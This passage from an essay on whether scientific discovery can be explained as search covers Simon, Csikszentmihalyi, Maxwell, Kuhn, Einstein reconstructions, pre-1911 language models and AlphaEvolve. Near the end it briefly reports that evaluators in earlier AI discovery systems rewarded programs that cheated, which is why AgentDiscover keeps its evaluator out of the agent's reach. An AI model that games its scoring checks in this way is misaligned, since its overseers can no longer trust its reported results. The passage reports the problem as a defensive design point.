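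The combined score for behaviour before drawing had a correlation of 0.54 with the drawing's originality (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and only 0.28 with its craftsmanship. When the researchers held the other ratings constant, the correlation with originality rose to 0.67 and the correlation with craftsmanship fell slightly below zero. Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. Eight of the 11 who had done the least problem finding had left art altogether.

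This is a small study from one school, and the judges agreed only weakly about which drawings were original. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality. In a follow-up eighteen years after graduation, some of the most gifted students were working in real estate, and one was a plumbing contractor. The women had scored higher than the men on creativity tests, but none of them was exhibiting. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that a person's creativity explains little unless you also consider the people who decide which work to accept.

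Still, if the main result holds, it supports Einstein and Infeld's claim that formulation matters, but it is much less clear that it counts against Simon. The students with the most original drawings handled more objects, considered less obvious ones and tried more things with them, which sounds like a wider search. Merely keeping the problem open for longer didn't help. How late in the session a drawing took its final structure had almost no relation to its originality (0.08). But the students had no goal test that anyone could have written down before they began.

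### Simon's reply to Csikszentmihalyi

In 1988 Csikszentmihalyi and Simon debated whether a search can find the right problem in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. Csikszentmihalyi held that finding the problem is what makes scientific discovery special, and that BACON's programmers had done this for it. According to Liu (1996), he also argued that when Newton solved the problem of universal gravitation, there was in an important sense no such law already there to find.

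Simon had already conceded part of this in a 1962 paper with Newell and Cliff Shaw, which Liu quotes. They wrote that "perhaps the real creativity lies in the problem selection" and admitted that their programs relied on programmers to supply significant problems. But they claimed that the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems in logic, did a little problem selection. It worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, conjectured another theorem that would help, and then tried to prove that one. Liu replies that the program could find only subproblems of a problem that somebody had assigned.

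In 1988 Simon went further and accused Csikszentmihalyi of "glorifying unreason". He argued that scientists use heuristics to find problems, just as they do to solve them. For example, when Hans Krebs took up a new academic post, his problem was to design a research programme. One rule he could follow was to use any comparative advantage he had. Fleming's rule was to stay alert for phenomena that violated his expectations.

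Csikszentmihalyi replied by asking whether every academic who needs tenure will therefore formulate a creative problem. He observed that students arrive at graduate school after 17 years of training in solving problems, yet few ever find even an interesting one for a thesis. This is a good answer, because almost any scientist can follow the rule "use your comparative advantage" and still have little idea which problem to choose. The rule falls far short of what the strong thesis requires.

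Some of his other demands are less relevant. He wanted a creative computer to have curiosity and motives, and to be able to refuse a problem or switch itself off. These traits might make it more like a scientist, but a machine could presumably find good problems without them. He partly conceded this when he wrote that programs limited to rational problem solving "may be better than we are, but they won't be like us".

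Simon had a better example from his own life. In 1935, as a student, he studied how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. Economics had taught him that a budget should be split so that the last dollar spent on maintenance does as much good as the last dollar spent on play leaders. Nobody in Milwaukee was splitting it that way, and he couldn't see how anyone could, since there was no way to weigh better leadership against more attractive playgrounds. He had found a new question, which was how people decide when they can't calculate the best option, and he was still working on it fifty-two years later.

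So one can find a problem by working on another one and noticing something unexpected, as KEKADA did with ornithine. But Simon only came across his question because a professor had assigned him to work on playgrounds. He acknowledged that his account doesn't explain where the first problem came from, "but one problem at a time!" He and Kulkarni also hadn't investigated which heuristics KEKADA would need to make Simon's own discovery.

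### The mutilated checkerboard

Simon's best evidence concerns representations. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring ones, so 32 dominoes can cover the board. If you cut off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

Nearly everyone starts by laying dominoes, in their head or on paper, and always ends up with squares they can't cover. These failures don't prove that no arrangement works, because the next one might. Craig Kaplan and Simon reported in *In Search of Insight* (1990) that a computer program had to make 758,148 placements to prove this by exhaustive search. One of their participants, a graduate student in chemical engineering, spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

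A much shorter way is to look at the colours of the squares. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour. If both missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain, so no arrangement of dominoes can cover them.

The person who sees this has stopped searching through arrangements and started counting colours. Puzzles like this differ from what *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) calls move problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, which come with a clearly defined representation. Theories like Simon's failed to explain insight, and some psychologists took this as a sign that insight is a special process. *What makes an insight problem?* mentions Kaplan and Simon's study as an exception.

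Kaplan and Simon gave people one of four versions of the board: a blank one, one with the usual alternating colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter" instead. All four pose the same problem, but people with the "bread" and "butter" board solved it fastest and those with the blank board were slowest. Colours are easy to ignore because checkerboards always have them. The word "butter" presumably makes people wonder why it is there, and bread and butter are also a familiar pair.

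People also found the answer by studying their failed attempts. However they laid the dominoes, the squares left over were the same colour. Kaplan and Simon called this heuristic *noticing invariants*, or looking for what stays the same across failures. People who noticed more invariants tended to solve the problem sooner. Hints and prior knowledge helped too, but this heuristic seemed to narrow the search most. On their account, when people's first search fails, they begin a second search through possible ways of representing the problem, and they feel insight when it succeeds.

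This is a strong reply to the claim that a change of representation can't be a search. Kaplan and Simon sped up or delayed the insight by changing the cues, as expected if people search among the features they notice. Simon also studied how much representation matters, using versions of the Tower of Hanoi that he and John Hayes wrote with identical moves but different stories. A referee had marked down their funding proposal, arguing that all such versions must be equally hard, but average solution times differed by a factor of up to 16.

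But the experiment also shows how much people can contribute without solving the problem. Printing "bread" and "butter" on the board did part of the second search for the participants. All of the participants, even those with the blank board, also knew that the puzzle was worth working on and had an answer.

### Who supplies the space of representations?

If people find a representation by searching, that search needs its own problem space, heuristics and goal test. Either somebody supplied these or another search found them, and that other search needs all three as well. The critic concludes that some step at the start was not a search.

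The critic is right about that, but the point is weaker than it seems, because people can't search forever either. Evolution gave them the ability to see colours and to notice that two things are alike, and school taught them arithmetic. Every search, by a person or a machine, therefore starts from something the searcher did not find by searching. The strong thesis can allow this, as long as someone can state the starting point beforehand.

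Sometimes nobody can identify a search that produced the right way to represent a problem. In 1956 Simon was trying to work out when an economist may study one part of an economy as if the rest didn't affect it. At some point he pictured a building divided into rooms, and the rooms into cubicles, all at different temperatures. Heat evens out quickly within a cubicle, more slowly within a room and most slowly across the whole building, so one can study each stage almost separately. From this picture he could see roughly what he had to prove. He looked for the search that had produced it, but wrote that he could not explain any further where it came from. By his own account, he, Newell and Shaw also did not choose among representations for their theory of problem solving, because the digital computer had just become available and they were already committed to writing the theory as a program.

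The philosopher Margaret Boden based her theory of creativity on a related distinction. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she separated *exploring* a space of ideas, which means finding new things that its rules allow, from *transforming* it, which means changing the rules so that people can think of things they couldn't think of before. One of her examples is Kekulé's benzene ring. Chemists had represented such molecules as open chains, and to arrive at a ring Kekulé had to drop the rule that the chain has ends.

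Boden's transformations look like exactly what a search can't do. In 2006 Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist, put her distinction into formal terms and reached a different conclusion. His framework has four main parts:

- *U* is the universe of all possible ideas.
- *R* is a set of rules that picks out the part of *U* that counts as the current space.
- *T* is a set of rules for getting from some ideas to others.
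- *E* is a set of rules for judging how valuable an idea is.

Exploration uses *T* to move around while *R* stays the same. Transformation changes *R* or *T*. But one can write down sets of rules and treat them as items in a larger space, which has its own rules for which sets are allowed, how to move between them and how to value them. Transforming the original space is then the same as exploring the larger one.

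The framework also describes three ways a search can get stuck. There may be nothing valuable anywhere in *U*, in which case the search is hopeless. There may be valuable ideas in *U* but none in the space that *R* picks out, so *R* needs to change. Or that space may contain valuable ideas that *T* never reaches, so *T* needs to change. The student with the 61 pages was in the second situation, since the space of domino arrangements contains no solution and the proof lies outside it. But the three cases can look alike to the person searching, and the student could observe only that he kept failing.

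Wiggins's result favours Simon, because it removes any difference in kind between transformation and search. But it does so partly by definition, since *U* contains every possible idea and so already includes whatever anyone thinks of next. Defenders of the weak thesis can similarly find a path to any discovery after it has been made. A programmer can't give a computer all of *U* and has to choose a language in which to write the rules. The search can't reach ideas that the language can't express, and this limit largely determines whether it can reach a new scientific concept.

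The other difficulty is *E*. Someone who searches among sets of rules needs a way to tell a good set from a bad one. This is easy for the checkerboard, because the original puzzle still provides a test. A representation is good if it leads to a covering or to a proof that there isn't one, and counting colours gives a proof in a few lines. Whenever the question stays fixed and only the way of stating it changes, the second search can use the goal test from the first, so the regress causes little trouble.

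The lack of a clear test does more harm when researchers also have to choose the question. They can sometimes judge a question by whether its answer would help with a larger one. Krebs could judge a question about urea by whether the answer would help explain how the body processes nitrogen, and that question by whether it would help explain metabolism. But each larger question is vaguer and harder to use as a test, and the chain eventually ends in something that somebody simply wants to know or achieve. In alignment research, it ends in wanting AI systems to act as intended. That aim is clear enough, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether to spend the next year studying flattery or deception.

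### What if a machine could ask every question?

Choosing good questions may matter only because people can pursue so few of them. Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist and AI researcher, made a similar argument in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), which calls for AI systems that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. A scientist has one career and a limited budget, and a bad choice of question can waste much of both. Kitano proposed that a machine should instead generate and check as many hypotheses as possible, expecting that some will be important or lead to later discoveries that are.

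Suppose one question in 10,000 leads to an important result and nobody can tell in advance which one. A scientist who pursues 50 questions in a career has about a one in 200 chance of finding an important result. A machine that pursues a million questions will find about 100. If each attempt costs a dollar, an important result costs about $10,000, and it would hardly be worth paying anybody to choose the questions.

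If each attempt costs $100,000, because it involves animals or a long training run, the same result costs a billion dollars when one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Someone whose questions succeed one time in a hundred would spend only $10 million. Choosing questions well is therefore worth more when trials are expensive, and Kitano's argument works best where they are nearly free. That is the case for many questions in mathematics and programming, but not for how a drug affects people over twenty years.

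The argument also assumes that the machine can recognise an important result. Suppose its test passes every important result but also one in a hundred worthless ones. From a million attempts, it will then report the 100 important results along with about 10,000 worthless ones, and somebody has to sort them. A second, independent test with the same error rate would leave only about 100 worthless ones. But where there is no reliable test, as in conceptual work on alignment, asking more questions only produces more results to sort.

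The machine can search only the questions that can be expressed in its language, even when trials are easy to run and the test is good. For example, someone who assumes that light arrives instantly will not ask how fast it travels, however many questions about light they list.

### AI systems that revise their own questions

Some AI researchers now want to build and train systems that can choose problems. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) describe an ordinary AI task as one where people supply the problem, representation, objective, tools and evaluator. They want systems that can revise this structure. The first abilities they list as necessary are finding unknowns worth pursuing, turning them into testable problems and constructing the variables needed to state those problems.

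Their diagnosis is close to Csikszentmihalyi's. They write that most current systems start from a structure people have chosen, and are much weaker when progress requires changing it. For example, if two explanations fit all the data equally well, a system may need a different measurement rather than more explanations. If a benchmark rewards a poor proxy, a better optimiser will only pursue the wrong goal faster. Much of the paper is a plan for building systems that can change their starting structure, but it includes a working drug-discovery project, GALILEO, in which laboratory results changed the system's confidence in different targets and which tests it ran next. This was a real revision of the research, although it took place within the search for a treatment.

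*Sage-Taiyi* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system that draws explicitly on Newell and Simon. It breaks a research question into a tree of smaller targets, and adds or revises targets as its ideas develop. One of its ten general heuristics is to restate a problem using different variables or relations. It also tracks what its ideas have in common, so if several depend on the same untested premise, it doesn't count their agreement as independent support. The system scored 54.0 on a benchmark of 265 tasks drawn from 50 papers, compared with 47.9 for the next best system. Part of the benchmark tests whether a system can rediscover known results, so that part has the same weakness as BACON's Kepler run.

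Its work with chemists avoids that weakness. The team reports raising the yield of one reaction from trace amounts to 84 per cent, and of another from 13 to 69 per cent. So a system that can revise its smaller questions can be useful in a real laboratory. But the question at the root of the tree stays fixed. In both cases it was how to get more of a chosen product from a reaction, and the yield gave the system a goal test almost as clear as pulling on the shackle of a lock.

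## Can a search produce a new concept?

A chemist can raise the yield of a reaction without a new concept of a molecule. But some of the most important discoveries in science required new concepts, and these are the hardest cases for the view that discovery is search, because a search can't find ideas that can't be expressed in the language it uses.

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, gave the best-known account of such changes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called most research *normal science*. As students, scientists learn a *paradigm*, a package of theory, methods and model solutions, and they then work on the puzzles it leaves open. They assume that each puzzle has a solution and know roughly what one would look like. These puzzles are close to what Simon called well-structured problems, and describing work on them as a search is consistent with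 Kuhn's account.

In a revolution, by contrast, results that don't fit the paradigm, or *anomalies*, pile up until scientists lose confidence in it, and most of them eventually adopt a new one. Kuhn argued that scientific terms then change their meaning. In Newton's mechanics, for example, a body's mass is constant, while in special relativity, as physicists usually taught it in Kuhn's day, mass grows with velocity. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called such theories *incommensurable*, and thought that their supporters partly fail to understand each other. Kuhn compared the change of paradigm to looking at a drawing of a duck and suddenly seeing a rabbit.

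The word "planet" shows why producing a new concept is difficult for a search. To Ptolemy's followers, planets were lights that wander among the fixed stars, so the sun and the moon were planets and the Earth was not. A table for finding Kepler's third law has a row for the Earth and a column for distance from the sun, so whoever made it had already accepted Copernicus's view that the Earth is a planet orbiting the sun. A program working from Ptolemy's planets would have no row for the Earth, and it couldn't add one by multiplying or dividing columns.

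Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, thinks Kuhn made conceptual change look more mysterious than it is. *How Do Scientists Think?* (Nersessian, 2024) argues that Kuhn and Feyerabend compared the concepts at the beginning and end of a revolution and skipped the decades in between. Notebooks, letters and drafts from those decades show scientists giving reasons for one step after another. For instance, physicists trained in Newtonian physics had to develop the theory of the electromagnetic field before anyone could arrive at relativity.

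### Maxwell's vortices and idle wheels

In the mid-nineteenth century, many physicists treated electric and magnetic forces as acting instantly across empty space, like Newton's gravity. Michael Faraday believed instead that something happens in the space between the objects. Iron filings around a magnet settle into curves, which he called lines of force, and he suspected that the force takes time to travel. In 1861 and 1862, James Clerk Maxwell turned this idea into mathematics by imagining a machine.

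Faraday's lines behave as if they pull along their length and push one another apart sideways. Maxwell looked for a mechanical system that does the same. A spinning ball of fluid bulges at its equator and shortens along its axis. A space full of tiny vortices, with their axes along the lines, would therefore pull along the lines and push sideways. Faster spin would mean a stronger magnetic force.

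But neighbouring vortices that spin the same way rub against each other, because their surfaces move in opposite directions where they touch. Engineers solve this problem in gears by putting an *idle wheel* between two wheels that must turn the same way. Maxwell likewise put a layer of small round particles between the vortices. If two neighbouring vortices spin equally fast, the particles between them turn on the spot, and if one spins faster, they roll along. Maxwell treated the moving particles as an electric current, and the relation between current and spin matched Ampère's law, which links currents to magnetism. The model also explained induction, because a vortex that speeds up pushes the particles next to it, just as a changing magnetic field drives a current in a wire.

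Maxwell still had to account for static electricity. He supposed that the medium was elastic, so the particles in an insulator could shift slightly and spring back. While they shift there is a brief current, even though no particle travels far. He added a term for this *displacement current* to Ampère's law. An elastic medium also carries waves, and he calculated from electrical measurements that these would travel at 193,088 miles per second. The physicist Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as 195,647. Maxwell concluded that light is a wave in the same medium. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* (Nappo, 2021) explains that interpreters have long found it puzzling that he drew such bold conclusions from analogies he had earlier presented as aids to understanding.

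Maxwell later dropped the wheels and derived his equations from general relations between kinetic and potential energy. In *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, Nersessian (2015) argues that he reached these relations only through the model. By then the relations described something new. As Davies (1999) summarises her account, Maxwell's final laws no longer fit the mechanical systems he had used to construct them.

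Maxwell's mistakes suggest that such models are part of a scientist's reasoning, though many philosophers and historians have treated them as mere aids to it. According to a summary of Nersessian's earlier work on the website CogSci Summaries, Maxwell at first had the displacement current going in the wrong direction, and Nersessian attributes such errors to his reasoning from the model. He would have had little reason to make them if he had already had the equations and added the model only for decoration.

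### How much of this was search?

Much of Maxwell's work on the model looks like search. He split the problem into parts and checked each version of the model against laws that experimenters had already established, which gave him a goal test. The idle wheels are a good example of means-ends analysis, since he added them after looking for a device that would remove the friction.

It's harder to say what space Maxwell was searching. Psychologists usually describe analogy as remembering a solved problem and adapting its solution, but Nersessian points out that Maxwell had no solved problem to remember and had to build one. Each of his models combined features of fluids and machines with features of electricity and magnetism, and had properties that neither side had alone.

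This doesn't refute Simon, since a chess program also reaches positions that nobody has listed. The question is whether someone could have stated the parts and the rules for combining them beforehand. In 1855 someone could have listed fluids, gears, springs and Faraday's findings, and written down the rule "combine some of these, see what follows, and fix what fails". But that rule leaves open which of a vast number of combinations to try. Maxwell's choices owed a lot to where he was. Nersessian (2009), in *Conceptual Change*, mentions his training in Scotland and Cambridge, colleagues who took Faraday's speculations seriously, and the Victorian fascination with machines. She thinks physicists on the Continent didn't find the equations in large part because they had different methods and assumptions.

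Two of Maxwell's decisions look least like search. He chose to work on Faraday's lines of force at all, and he later gave up the wheels in his mechanical model but kept the displacement current. He couldn't have decided to keep it from the known laws, because nobody had measured a displacement current. Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in the laboratory only in the late 1880s, after Maxwell's death.

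Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, writes that many forms of creative reasoning can't be reduced to an algorithm, and that good use of them can still lead to wrong answers. The second point is true of every heuristic. The first would refute the strong thesis, but the Maxwell case doesn't establish it, because the case shows only that nobody has written the algorithm down.

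Her research group has also watched a concept change. In one laboratory, researchers grew between 15,000 and 60,000 rat neurons on a dish with 64 electrodes and tried to get the network to learn. The neurons kept firing in bursts across the whole dish. The researchers classed the bursts as *noise*, a term from engineering, and spent over a year learning how to quiet them, but the network still didn't learn. Then one of them built a computer simulation of a dish and animated its activity. The researchers noticed that the bursts followed only a few recurring patterns, so they might be signals. Treating the bursts as noise had led them to suppress activity they needed.

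A better search for ways to quiet the dish would not have helped them. They made progress instead by noticing what stayed the same from one burst to the next, the heuristic that also helped people with the mutilated checkerboard problem.

### Analogy as an operator

If concepts change through steps like these, a programmer can try to turn the steps into operators. The philosopher Paul Thagard attempted this in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992). He represented a field's concepts as a network whose links show which things are kinds or parts of others, and he classified the ways such a network can change. In "branch jumping", a concept moves to another part of the tree of kinds, as the Earth did when Copernicus made it a planet. In "tree switching", the principle that organizes the whole tree changes, as when Darwin based classification on descent instead of likeness. New concepts can also come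 from combining old ones. An earlier program of Thagard's formed the concept of a sound wave from "sound" and "wave".

Thagard also wrote a program, ECHO, that chooses between rival theories. It links each hypothesis to the evidence it explains, puts negative links between hypotheses that contradict each other, and adjusts the strength of each hypothesis until the network settles. Given Lavoisier's case for oxygen and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, it chose the oxygen theory. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can compare theories across a revolution. But Thagard had written out both theories for ECHO in the same notation, so it didn't have to produce the concept of oxygen. Branch jumping also leaves part of the discovery unexplained. A program that can move any object into any category can classify the Earth as a planet, but it can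 also classify a candle as one, so it needs some reason to try the Earth first.

Analogy can supply a reason. Suppose a doctor has rays that will destroy a tumour, but at full strength they will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. In a different story, a general can't send his whole army down one road to a fortress because of mines, so he divides it among several roads and the groups arrive together. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that a good analogy carries over a connected system of relations and ignores superficial likeness. Soldiers don't resemble rays, but in both cases dividing the force avoids the damage and still achieves the goal, so the doctor should aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

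Gentner and colleagues turned this into a working program. Gentner (1997) later described four mechanisms by which analogy can change concepts, using Kepler as the example. Kepler wanted to know how the sun could move the planets when nothing visible connects them. He compared the sun's power to its light, which also crosses empty space and weakens with distance. This explained why the outer planets move more slowly. His physics was wrong, but the idea that the sun moves the planets was a large step away from treating astronomy as pure geometry.

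So analogy can serve as an operator, but it is hard to choose what to apply it to. Nersessian reports that people in experiments seldom use a story they have just read unless someone gives them a hint, though they draw analogies easily in their own work, where they know the material. Keith Holyoak and Thagard argued that the goal of the problem must also guide which relations carry over. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter made the same complaint about Gentner's program as about BACON, that people had already described both sides of the analogy in matching terms.

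That complaint applies less to a language model, which has seen fortresses, tumours and almost everything else described in many different terms. But Maxwell's kind of analogy is still hard, because he had to invent the thing he compared the field to.

### Einstein's local time in eight steps

In *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, the physicists Aguilar and Aguirre (2025) try to write down operators for a famous conceptual change. They use type theory, a branch of logic in which every expression has a *type* that fixes what kind of thing it is. Programmers use types to stop a computer from adding a number to a name. Aguilar and Aguirre add rules by which a concept's type can change.

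Two of their rules apply when an expression of type A turns out to equal one of type B. The *concept change* rule treats the two expressions as one thing with both types, while the *distinction* rule keeps one and rejects the other as impossible.

They apply the first rule to starlight. Because the Earth moves, an astronomer has to tilt the telescope slightly, by about 20 seconds of arc, much as someone walking through rain has to tilt an umbrella. If only relative motion matters, the tilt should be the same when we treat the Earth as resting and the star as moving. On the old way of changing viewpoint, in which everyone shares the same time *t*, the tilt disappears. Hendrik Lorentz had a different way, which replaces *t* with a "local time":

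*t′* = *t* − *ux*/*c*²

Here *u* is the relative speed, *x* the position along the direction of motion and *c* the speed of light. A light wave *f*(*ωt* − *ky*) then becomes *f*(*ωt* − *k*(*u*/*c*)*x* − *ky*), because *ω* = *kc*. The new term in *x* tilts the wave by about *u*/*c*, the angle astronomers observe.

Lorentz regarded local time as a mathematical fiction. In the reconstruction, which follows the historian John Norton, Einstein starts from the same view. Local time has the type *artificial*, so anything calculated from it does too, including the tilted wave. But astronomers see the tilt, so the wave also has the type *empirical*, and the concept change rule gives the wave both types. Reasoning backwards from the wave implies that local time must have both types as well, so it could simply be time. Since local time depends on relative motion, time would then be relative.

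Aguilar and Aguirre also had a computer search for this path. It could use any of six operations at each of eight steps, which allows up to 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) chains, though many break the rules. With hand-written constraints, their best method succeeded in all 150 runs after trying about 35 chains. Without the constraints, a method that used a small neural network needed about 558 chains, and the other two methods succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time even after trying 1,000.

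This is more than a weak-thesis redescription, because the steps are explicit enough to run. But Aguilar and Aguirre gave the program the answer as its goal. Its score measured how close each step came to that answer, and the neural network had learned from earlier searches for it. They acknowledge that a realistic goal would be a constraint on the answer. They also supplied Lorentz's formula, the relevant observation and the labels "artificial" and "empirical".

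The deeper gap in Aguilar and Aguirre's account is that they have formalised two rules but not how to choose between them. In their second case, Einstein at sixteen imagined travelling alongside a light wave, which would then look frozen. At any single instant, a frozen wave and a moving one have the same formula, so either rule applies. Under the concept change rule, light could be both moving and frozen. Einstein used the distinction rule instead and decided that frozen waves don't exist. He was right to separate the two concepts here, and also right to merge them in the first case.

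### Theories that nobody had thought of

A searcher can also fail without noticing. Scientists often argue by elimination, ruling out every explanation they can think of except one, and this works only if the right explanation is on their list. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that it often hasn't been, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted and that the evidence of the time supported as well as the theories they held.

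Stanford's main examples come from theories of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. He didn't consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford argues that Darwin had trouble even understanding this idea when his cousin Francis Galton proposed something like it. Similarly, Maxwell didn't consider that light might need no medium. He wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that there could be "no doubt" that a material substance fills the space between the planets.

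Suppose the evidence leads scientists to give the best of three theories a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming that one of the three is true. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the true theory is one nobody has thought of, the best theory's chance is only 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6). More evidence of the same kind may rule out the other two theories without reducing the 40 per cent.

One objection is that science now has far more people and better instruments, so its lists of candidate theories are longer. Stanford has replied that peer review and competition for grants make scientists more cautious about strange ideas. A better objection is that incomplete lists do less damage than he suggests, since physicists kept Maxwell's equations after they gave up the ether.

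The problem affects machines as much as people. A program can list a great many theories and still leave out the true one, and a model trained on human writing may overlook what the writers overlooked. So when an AI system reports that it can find no other explanation, that is evidence that none exists only if the system usually finds other explanations when they do exist. We can test this on past cases where people missed an explanation that we now know.

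### Models that stop before the breakthrough

One way to test whether a search can produce a new concept is to train a model only on text from before a breakthrough and see whether it can make the breakthrough. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed ending the training text at 1911 and asking the model for general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether AI systems can rediscover a range of known breakthroughs. In this version, the AI can ask for experiments, and people give it the results of any that were possible at the time.

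Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are good at generalising from data and increasingly good at deduction, but that neither leads to general relativity. Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, and he couldn't deduce the assumptions his deductions started from. He needed *abduction*, or coming up with a hypothesis that would explain what one has seen. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of this leap and proposes combining them with models that simulate the physical world.

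The results so far fit his prediction but are only weak evidence for it. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, it has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (fragments of words). Hla described phenomena to it such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a September survey of such attempts, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports that the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its output was plausible period prose that showed no understanding of the physics.

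An experiment on astronomy ended much the same way. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters that learned only from texts in which the Earth stands still. It sometimes produced phrases about a moving Earth, but never a coherent argument that the Earth moves. The phrases became less common after further training on geocentric astronomy. The researchers think the main limitation may be that such a small model can't sustain an explanation over several sentences.

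These failures show little, because a model that can't keep an argument together couldn't have done the ordinary physics of 1900 either. A fair test would first check that the model can do that physics. Bigger models need more text, and the amount that survives from before 1900 is limited. An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at MIT is more informative, because they could simulate as much data as they liked. As 张 describes it, they gave a model many artificial planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about them, but it came up with a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them.

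Success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge leaks into the training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, and describes such models as "contamination-free by construction". Yet 张 reports that the team found their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Such leaks can happen when documents carry the wrong date or scanned collections mix old pages with new ones.

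Researchers have started to measure the leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for them with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak, though even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account of it. Another check is whether a model assigns lower probability to text about later years. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of classical Chinese, found that this check isn't enough, because models trained on older text show this drop whether or not their training text stops in 1840. Such a test can also miss a single misdated textbook, which might be enough for a model to reproduce relativity without discovering it.

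The way people pose a question can also reveal the answer. Hla gave his model the thought experiment about a man in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity, but choosing that thought experiment was a large part of Einstein's achievement. AInstein, a test by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, may have the same problem because somebody has to turn each landmark discovery into a puzzle without the technical terms. Even with Hassabis's cutoff of 1911, the model would start with much of the conceptual work done, because by then Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

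For a success to be convincing, the model's training text must not leak the theory, and the model would have to propose it without hints and give reasons for preferring it to the alternatives. The reasons matter because a researcher who knows the answer can pick one good reply out of ten thousand bad ones, and the researcher is then acting as the goal test. Meeting all these conditions would be strong evidence for the strong thesis, because people would have fixed the text and the procedure beforehand and the run would have produced the new concept.

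An AI system that can rediscover old theories still might not find the next relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes also testing AI systems on finding the hidden laws of artificial worlds. If the systems can do this and rediscover old theories, but make no comparable advance in today's physics, the obstacle may be the physics rather than the AI. The remaining theories may be too complicated to find this way, or impossible to test with any experiment we can run.

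## What do AI's recent discoveries in mathematics and science show?

It is hard to test whether a machine can rediscover relativity because so much existing text contains the answer. Open problems have no published answer, and in mathematics a program can check a proposed proof line by line. During 2026, AI systems solved many open mathematical problems, including the most famous one. These cases are much better evidence about the search view than BACON's Kepler run, although people still chose the problems and sometimes did much more.

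### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is close to a textbook example of search. A language model writes short programs, the system runs and scores them, and the model then varies the best ones. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) explains that many similar systems divide the work in the same way. An *evaluator* scores each candidate program, a *search algorithm* picks earlier candidates to show the model, and the model, called the *proposer*, reads them and writes a new one.

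Suppose the problem is to place 15 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A first program might divide the square into 16 equal cells and put a circle of radius 0.125 in 15 of them, for a total of 1.875. The model receives this program and its score, and might write a new version that expands the neighbouring circles into the empty cell. The evaluator checks for overlaps, adds up the radii and records the new total, and the cycle starts again.

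AlphaEvolve keeps the best candidate of each of several types and lets separate populations of programs develop side by side, because if the search algorithm always picked the top scorer, the model would soon be making tiny adjustments to a single design. With this method, AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems.

This comes close to what the strong thesis requires. Before the run, people fix the space (all programs in some language), the goal test (the score) and the rule for choosing what to vary. The model learned the other heuristics in training. They are also fixed before the run, but as billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. So AlphaEvolve supports Simon's claim that search can be enough for discovery, but it doesn't provide the theory of discovery he wanted. It has little bearing on where problems come from,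 because it only works on problems that already have a score.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could run the search as well. They cite a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. In their system, AgentDiscover, an AI agent decides which past attempts to look up, what experiments to run and when to change direction. Every attempt goes into a database. When the agent stalls, it records what it has learned and stops. A new agent then takes over with the database but without its predecessor's train of thought, because agents with a long history tend to stick to their early ideas.

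On eleven standard tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat every rival system that used the same model. Its programs would also have come first in seven past programming contests. So a machine now does one more job that people used to do, as Simon expected. People still write the goal test, called the evaluator, and AgentDiscover runs it where the agent can't tamper with it. This is justified because the team found that several evaluators from earlier work would give high scores to programs that cheated, the same weakness EURISKO's ratings had.

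### August: a theorem out of a failed attempt

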